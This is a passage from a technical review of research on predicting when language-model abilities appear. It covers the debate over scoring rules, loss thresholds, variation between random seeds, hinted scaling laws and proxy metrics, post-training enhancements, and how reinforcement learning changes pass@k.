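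Berti and colleagues also question the BIG-Bench analysis. To screen for emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the gap between the best and worst results by the median change from one model size to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, a case counted as emergent only if this score exceeded 100. If four increasingly large models got 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the emergence score would be 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. This weakens the screening but not the finding about the two scoring rules, because that finding came from a list that another researcher had compiled by hand.

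Berti and colleagues add that a few tasks jumped even under scoring rules that give partial credit. One example is translation from French to English, scored by BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that a translation shares with a reference. This example is weak evidence because BLEU can itself produce jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the score can drop to zero when no sequence of one particular length matches the reference.

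### Scores plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged the scoring explanation more strongly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token across its training text. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text and with the same design, and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

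Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems, each in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Chance was about 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score began to improve earlier, which makes it harder to interpret. Du and colleagues argue that this improvement isn't always real progress, and arithmetic supports them. A model that guesses at random among four options with complete confidence averages a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it spreads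 its probability evenly, it gets 0.75 without knowing any more. Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems, so the evidence against the scoring explanation covers only two of the four sets.

Once the loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually, so a forecaster who sees the first part of the climb can extend the trend. Before that point, there is no trend to extend. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on the four hard test sets.

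The threshold is also hard for other developers to reuse, because a loss of 2.2 depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which two models had the same perplexity, a measure computed from the loss, but very different abilities after their training data had changed. Loss is therefore a better guide to abilities within one developer's series of similar models than across the industry.

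### A Korean puzzle that models solve in steps

In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) tested whether errors that build up over several steps could explain a jump in real models' abilities. They wrote software that generates puzzles about Korean customs. In one puzzle, someone says on Korean Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after that birthday. It has to recall the date of the holiday, count back two days, add three and convert the result to the lunar calendar. A second set of puzzles asks for a person's zodiac animal and needs up to seven steps.

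Models trained with less than about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP solved almost none of the puzzles, and scores rose sharply for models trained with more. The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 45%. The software also writes out a correct solution, so Son and colleagues could use GPT-4o to find the step at which each answer went wrong.

Son and colleagues set aside the five strongest models and fitted a straight line to the accuracy of the others at each step. The line correctly predicted the strong models' accuracy at every intermediate step, but not at the last one. The last step of the zodiac puzzle is a simple division, so a large model is unlikely to gain a new ability there. Son and colleagues think errors had accumulated along the way. They also think smaller steps would show steady progress throughout, but they didn't test this.

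The experiment has only 50 puzzles in each set, so one puzzle changes a score by two percentage points, and a model that solves none could still have a true success rate of about 6%. GPT-4o also graded its own answers. Even so, a forecaster who had studied only the weaker models would have correctly predicted performance on the intermediate steps but not on the finished puzzle.

### When a smooth measure helps a forecaster

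Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after they knew where the jumps were. With dozens of scoring rules available, someone looking back at a jump has a good chance of finding one that makes it disappear. A forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand, and several candidates may give different dates. Wei and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving while the ordinary scores were still close to chance, but they couldn't use the loss to predict how large a model would have to be before the scores rose.

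The forecaster also has to know how the measure relates to success on the whole task. In the 20-step example, a predicted accuracy of 0.95 per step, give or take 0.02, means the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The number of steps matters just as much. At 0.95 per step, a 10-step task succeeds 60% of the time and a 40-step task 13% of the time.

Real errors are not independent either. More answers will be fully correct than the formula predicts if errors cluster in a few hard cases, or if an agent notices and repairs its mistakes. An early mistake that spoils every later step makes the model look worse at those steps than it is. Methods that forecast a score while it is still zero must account for these effects.

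Even when an ability is not emergent, the jump may be real for the person using the system. Suppose an agent needs 20 correct steps to fix a bug, and its error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every year. Its success rate is 1% at the start, 12% after one year, 36% after two and 60% after three. An employer who needs it to succeed more than half the time would have no use for it until the third year, even though its error rate had halved every year.

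The argument does change what a score near zero means. If a model already does each step of a task fairly well, a forecast that it will complete the whole task rests more on demonstrated ability than the score suggests. The argument is much less useful for forecasting how well models will choose which product to build, because nobody has identified steps in that task whose accuracy researchers can measure and multiply.

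### Repeating the same training run

Most of these studies trained only one model of each size and design. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues asked what happens when researchers repeat the training with different random starting values, or seeds.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that generalised well to the longer sums and one that failed. The most common result jumped abruptly at a certain size, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. In a similar counting task, a researcher using only one seed could have seen either a sudden jump or a steady rise with model size, depending on the seed.

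Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some still failed, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around that level or better. The jump therefore came largely from learning the answer format, which is a much smaller gain than learning the subjects.

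The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. This counts against the view that continuous measures always remove jumps, and also against the view that an ability unlocks at one fixed size. The addition task did have a minimum size, since no model with fewer than three layers generalised, but the first successes came at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded.

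*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) supplied a mechanism for the sudden appearance of abilities. The experiment used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

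Within a single training run, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Because this measure is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy could already do the rest of the task but had not learned which earlier tokens to use.

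This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can gain an ability abruptly, though only for small models and tasks that require predicting a single token. Nobody has repeated the experiment on models as large as those companies now sell, because training even a few of them from different seeds would be extremely expensive. If large models behave the same way, the sensible forecast is a probability that the next one will have the ability, and its developer will see only one of the possible outcomes.

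Averages over many models can hide such leaps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transitions on any of them. Some curves fell at larger sizes. This is compatible with the work on seeds, because pooling models that learn a skill at different sizes will produce a smooth curve even if each learns it abruptly.

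### How recent reviews describe the disagreement

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described a debate over whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly and how far ahead anyone can predict them, and noted that some abilities looked more gradual under continuous measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still presents the question largely as a disagreement between Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues, and leaves out most of what researchers have learned since 2023.

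Following a 2025 paper by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, Berti and colleagues argue that no graph of scores, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent. They look instead for a simple mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour, and for cases where changing the mechanism changes the behaviour. Baherwani and colleagues' transplanted attention patterns are evidence of this kind. Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way. Their standard is useful for explaining an ability that has already appeared, but to predict one, a forecaster would need to find the mechanism while it was still incomplete.

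In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues state that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They give as an example the jump in models' ability to add large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. They report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

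## Methods for predicting scores on tasks where models now fail

Developers often predict a large model's performance by training several small ones and fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error or score to its size, data or training compute. Scaling laws work well for pre-training loss, which falls steadily as models grow. They work less well for task scores, and they fail when the small models score near zero, because those scores show no trend to extrapolate.

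Suppose a model trained with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP gets one question right out of 1,000, and a model trained with ten times as much compute gets a few more. Forecasters often fit such scores with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs and levels off near 100%. Drawing it through the two scores gives these forecasts for a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP:

| Right answers out of 1,000 at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Forecast score at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
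|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 51% |

A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would get between two and nine answers right about 93% of the time. Luck alone could therefore move the forecast from below 1% to above 40%.

The same thing happens with real models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the largest model, which actually scored 12%.

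### Why scores are less regular than loss

Scores can be hard to predict even when models do better than chance. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied why this happens on multiple-choice tests. They ran five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute.

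A multiple-choice score is calculated from the model's probabilities in three steps. The first step takes the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write next. The second divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and the third marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the initial probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the division, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the number further.

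Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict the probability a model will give each wrong option, as well as the right one. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly if it spreads the rest evenly, but incorrectly if it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option. The probabilities of the wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude between cases in which the right answer is equally likely, and averaging over many questions does not cancel out these differences.

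Using the Brier score had removed some apparent jumps in the 2023 experiments on scoring rules, but it did not restore the lost regularity in this case, so a measure that changes smoothly can still be hard to forecast.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) counted how often task scores follow a simple formula. They plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 tasks (39%), scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, changed direction, showed no trend, scattered too widely, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

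The trends also depended on choices that seem minor. Researchers comparing models trained on different text must measure their loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues switched that shared text from web pages to program code, the training data that had seemed better for a reading test seemed worse. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer options.

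The 39% is the share of tasks on which a formula fits existing results. A formula can fit those results well and still mispredict the scores of larger models, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. On the other hand, Lourie and colleagues took all their data from two projects, and they accept that better technique might make scaling laws more reliable.

Some later evidence supports that hope. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the researchers could not find a usable scaling law. The law became clear with 64 combinations, and with 256 it was accurate enough to forecast larger models. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning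 makes a trend look noisy or absent. However, the experiment forecast loss rather than task scores, and small errors still grew with extrapolation. Nobody has shown how much better tuning would raise the 39%.

### Borrowing results from other models

A forecaster whose own models all fail may be able to use results from other people's models. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on 56,143 past results from BIG-Bench to predict the score for a new combination of model, task and number of worked examples in the prompt. The network accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores on randomly chosen combinations, and 86% when whole model families and whole tasks were withheld from training.

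The network that Ye and colleagues trained to predict scores did almost as well on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent as it did on other tasks. They suggest that its training data already included the same jump in another model, or in the same model with a different number of examples in the prompt. This kind of prediction helps a developer who is catching up with the leaders, but it can't help anyone forecast what the leaders' next models will do.

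*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined results from about 100 public models. Its method assumes that a model's many scores depend on a few underlying abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. On this assumption, several emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models. Scores on simple benchmarks also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents.

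A related method did badly when van Adrichem and colleagues tried it on models that score near zero. They used Delphi, a series of open models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The method first uses compute to estimate how well a larger model will predict the text of worked solutions to a set of problems, then converts that figure into a success rate. When the researchers fitted both steps to the small models, the forecasts for the largest model stayed near zero and were wrong by 16 to 24 percentage points, because the data for the conversion step again contained only failures.

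Adding eleven outside models that could already solve many of the problems made the conversion reliable, but a developer training the strongest model in the world has no stronger models to add. Even with the added models, small errors in the first step still led to large errors in the forecast when the target was much larger than the fitted models.

A neural network can also learn the shapes that scores tend to follow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the histories of open models. After seeing the first 20% of a new training run, the network forecast scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. The standard curves did about four times worse on unfamiliar kinds of model than on familiar ones. Because the network needs scores from the run it is predicting, a developer could use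 it to revise a forecast during training but not to make one before training starts.

### Looking for progress before the score moves

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task itself (fine-tuning). This lowered the capability threshold at which models began to score above chance. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data and fitted a formula to how the threshold moved, which let them estimate the threshold for models without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, using only small models, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would score above chance.

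A fourfold increase in training compute takes only about ten months if compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate. The researchers also chose benchmarks on which larger open models already did well, so they knew there was a threshold to find.

A model that cannot write a solution may still predict the important steps in one written by an expert. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to compare failing models. They run an expert's solution through each model and record statistics about its predictions at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among its top five guesses and how uncertain the prediction was. Combining ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

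Patel and colleagues tested 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They learned to combine proxy metrics from four benchmarks at a time and used the combination to rank the models on the other two. These rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking the models by ordinary loss on web text gave a correlation of 0.36, and the best single metric they could pick in advance gave 0.54. In a separate experiment, using proxy metrics roughly halved the error of forecasts that extrapolated a training run to 18 times as much compute.

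A ranking can show that one failing model is closer to success than another without showing when either will succeed. To convert the metrics into a success rate, a forecaster must know how they relate to accuracy, and measuring that relationship again requires accuracy above zero. The method also requires written solutions, which three leading open models produced in the ranking experiment.

### What a given amount of compute can reach

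The forecasts above mostly start from models straight out of pre-training, but the systems people use have had further training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how much that further training can achieve. They collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of the finished models do not exceed. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark and 42% on graduate science questions.

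The boundaries were tested over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but in mathematics the boundary kept rising.

This check covers only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, so it tests whether the boundary is stable over time but not whether it extends to larger models. Mathematics is also an exception, because a forecaster who trusted the old boundary would have set the limit too low for one of the fastest-improving abilities. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the other boundaries too.

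In the comparison, models fresh from pre-training were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. A low score from such a model is therefore better evidence of a real limit when the test measures knowledge than when it measures mathematics.

### Adding hints until small models succeed

Van Adrichem and colleagues, at Stanford University, found a more direct way to estimate a slope from near-zero scores. They gradually add hints to a test until small models begin to pass it. They then measure how scores depend on both the hint level, H, and the size of the model, and calculate what a larger model would score on the original test, where H = 0.

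Two of the three methods for giving hints put part of a correct worked solution in the model's prompt, with H as the share shown. Truncation shows the first part, so H = 0.3 reveals the first 30%. Masking shows the whole solution with a random selection of its words hidden. Both methods first remove the final answer so that models can't simply copy it.

Logit mixing brings in a stronger model as a teacher. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. At every token, the researchers add the two models' logits together:

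mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit.

As H rises, the teacher has more influence, until in effect it writes the whole answer.

Scores rose smoothly with the hint level under both masking and truncation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Delphi models scored near zero without hints until training compute reached about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. When half the words of the solution were visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each hint level, and raising the hint level had much the same effect as using a larger model.

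A single formula describes both effects:

L(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) σ(β<sub>1</sub>C + β<sub>2</sub>H + β<sub>3</sub>)).

L(C, H) is the predicted share of correct answers. C is the base-10 logarithm of the model's training FLOP or number of parameters, so adding one to C means a tenfold increase in scale. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is the sigmoid. Inside it, β<sub>1</sub> is the effect of scale, β<sub>2</sub> is the effect of hints, and β<sub>3</sub> shifts the whole curve to reflect easier or harder tasks. A is the ceiling that scores approach, and L on its own is the level from which the curve rises. The prediction is the floor, F, whenever the rest of the formula gives a lower value, so predicted scores can stay flat before they rise.

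Suppose, with invented numbers, that β<sub>1</sub> is 1.5 and β<sub>2</sub> is 6. Giving the model half the solution raises H by 0.5, which adds 3 inside the sigmoid. A hundredfold increase in compute raises C by two, which also adds 3. A model trained with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP will therefore score as well with that hint as a 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP model without it. The forecaster estimates β<sub>1</sub> by comparing small models at the same hint level, and β<sub>2</sub> by comparing the same model's scores at different hint levels. To predict a larger model's score without a hint, the forecaster then enters that model's scale and sets H to zero.

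### How well the hinted forecasts did

For their main test on GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing. The teacher, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, had the worked solution in its prompt. They fitted the formula to Delphi models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and used it to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much. That model solved 25.9% of the problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

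The method was also tested on released model families, using AIME problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was closer to the largest model's score than the standard law's forecast in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the Qwen2.5 case, where the standard law had missed by 88 points, the hinted forecast from the same two models missed by 3. Across all three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

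The standard law's 21-point error is easy to beat, since in many of these cases there is almost no signal for it to fit. The 4.3-point error is more informative. If a model will really score 12%, a typical forecast would be about 8% or 16%, which is accurate enough to tell whether an ability is coming but not to plan around a particular success rate.

Part of the accuracy may also be luck. When the researchers forecast more than tenfold beyond the Delphi models they had fitted, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation alone gave ones that were much too high. The average was accurate because these errors offset each other, which may not happen on another task.

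Random variation between training runs also matters, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers trained each Delphi model below the largest size from three random seeds and averaged the scores. Forecasts with logit mixing then had a mean error of 3.3 points over nine choices of which models to fit, compared with 10.2 points with one seed at each size. The largest model had only one seed, so another run might have scored higher or lower than its 25.9%.

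All of these models already existed, and the researchers had seen how scores varied across whole model families before they chose the formula. Publishing a forecast before anyone trained the target model would be a stricter test.

### What makes a hint informative

Making a test easier is not enough. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the correct answer with probability H and otherwise left them to work alone. A model's score is then

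H + (1 − H) × its score without help.

When two models both score zero on a task without help, giving them half of a worked solution can help show which is closer to success, because a better model is more likely to be able to finish it. Hints don't show this, because the two models get identical scores at every hint level.

Counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds also makes a test easier. This usually improved on the standard law, but it did worse than the average of truncation and masking.

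Even informative hints can mislead. The smallest Delphi models could make little use of written solutions, and models below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation even when they were given the whole solution up to the answer. Logit mixing avoids this problem but has another. In the Qwen2.5 family, some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at moderate hint levels, because their own token preferences were weak and the teacher's logits easily outweighed them. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed this, but the researchers chose the correction after seeing the problem.

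### Which tasks hints can reach

Truncation and masking require a correct solution to every problem, and logit mixing requires a stronger teacher. For the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, leading AI models wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer. They used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed questions they could generate correct solutions for. Other AI systems could therefore already solve the problems that the small models could not.

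If no AI system can do a task, people have to write the solutions. Programmers could supply repairs for a difficult bug, but collecting enough examples of a project that takes a team several months would be slow and expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that an agent could start partway through a successful attempt and try to finish it, but they did not test this.

The paper's main results exclude combinations of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero, because predicting another zero would be trivial. They also exclude those in which every model already scored above zero. But families that never improve would be a good check for false alarms, since the formula might predict gains that do not occur. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters all scored between 2.1% and 3.2%, with no steady rise, and the main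 results for that benchmark exclude this family. The median error of 4.3 points is therefore better evidence about how large a rise will be than about whether one will happen.

If people have specified a task and can solve it, giving a model hints can raise a near-zero score enough for a forecaster to extrapolate from it. On the five-step scale, this makes some tasks at step 4 behave more like the harder cases at step 2. Hints don't help with a task like choosing which product to build, because nobody can write a reference solution in advance. Forecasters also can't use hints for an ability that nobody has yet turned into a set of problems.

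### Warning signs inside a model

Baherwani and colleagues traced a sudden ability to particular attention heads, which suggests that forecasters might watch for the parts of an ability's mechanism as they form. Howe (2026) tried this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In small two-layer models trained on an artificial language, a head that attends to the previous token formed before induction appeared, giving a warning about 15% of the training run in advance.

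Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, and trained ten models in conditions that prevented induction from developing. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten. An amended rule, which also requires the model's behaviour to have started improving, gave none. The work is a preprint by a single author and covers one ability in small models. The method also depends on knowing which mechanism to watch, and researchers have not identified one for most abilities that concern forecasters.

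## Abilities that models have but ordinary tests do not show

A model can score near zero on a task because it lacks the ability, or because the test doesn't bring the ability out. The difference matters for near-term forecasts because pre-training a new model takes weeks or months, while writing a better prompt can take minutes and a little further training can take only days. An ability that a model already has but nobody has brought out can therefore appear in use within weeks, and people will probably describe it as new. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

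### How much prompts, tools and further training have added

The best-known example is step-by-step prompting. In 2022, researchers reported that language models solve more problems, without retraining, when the prompt encourages them to write out their reasoning before they answer. The effect is usually greater in larger models, so tests on small ones can understate it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many such improvements, which it calls post-training enhancements, by expressing each as a multiple of training compute. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the enhancement as a model trained with a larger amount, C′, does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

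In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier, which is a model trained to judge solutions, chose the best. This beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Other estimates include:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original compute | Cost per answer |
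|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| A calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
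| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. If training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, a gain of 5 equals about a year of that growth and a gain of 25 about two years, but only on the task in question. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Some of the enhancements used less than 0.01% of a model's training compute, which for GPT-4 would be less than $5,000, so far more people can bring out an ability than can train a leading model.

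Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. For one combination of enhancements, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and they accept that some results look implausibly high. They also didn't know how much several enhancements would help when combined, so a forecaster can't simply multiply the gains. Developers now train nearly all their models to follow instructions, so current scores already include the gain from that training.

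The scores of base models, which have only been through pre-training, can be misleading. More recently, Zhang and colleagues found that these scores sometimes fell as training compute rose, while the best scores after further training rose much more consistently.

### Success in at least one of many attempts

Researchers can look for hidden ability by letting a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

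pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time therefore has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

| Success per attempt | 8 attempts | 100 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% | 23% |
| 2% | 15% | 87% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts, count the successes, and calculate what share of the possible sets of k attempts include at least one success. For example, if two of ten attempts succeed, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no success, so pass@5 is 78%.

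A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over all its problems. One model might solve each problem in 2% of its attempts, while another might always solve the same 2% of the problems. Both have a pass@1 of 2%, but the first has a pass@100 of 87% and the second has 2%.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

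Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for one model with 7 billion parameters on 821 competition-level mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

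| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not, and failed four that the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did widen the range.

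The narrowing appears less consistently than the lack of any large gain. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms. On an easier benchmark, with 256 attempts allowed, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%).

Luck explains little of the base models' success, though it could have helped. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time and 256 guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had given at least one valid solution to five of six hard problems they could judge, and to 24 of 25 in a set of school problems.

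Several later experiments support their view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the researchers let the original model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. The paper attributes most of the benefit of short training to better formatting, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model tends to write but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

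In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers first taught models to solve problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or in either direction, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models that had learned only forwards reasoning stopped improving at about 60%, and those that had learned only backwards reasoning stopped at about 50%. The model that had learned both did better because reinforcement learning could select the direction that suited each problem.

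This is partly because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward. Developers often let a model make only eight attempts at each problem during training. If its success rate is 0.1%, all eight will fail more than 99% of the time.

### Evidence that training can extend a model's range

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but makes the model concentrate on fewer kinds of solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 rounds on the same set of problems. Between the fifth round and the last, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell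 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Chance alone would produce some of these changes. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% on a problem would fail all 256 attempts about 46% of the time, and would then succeed at least once in the next 256 about 54% of the time.

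Their better evidence comes from training only on problems the model had just failed on all eight attempts. There was no correct answer to reward, so this training could only make the failed answers less likely. Pass@256 still rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that learning hard problems can extend a model's range but makes it forget easier ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report which problems a model loses during training as well as its final score.

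The result may also depend on when the training takes place. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a model from pre-training. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1. However, the base model might still catch up with more than 32 attempts, as it often did with more attempts in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

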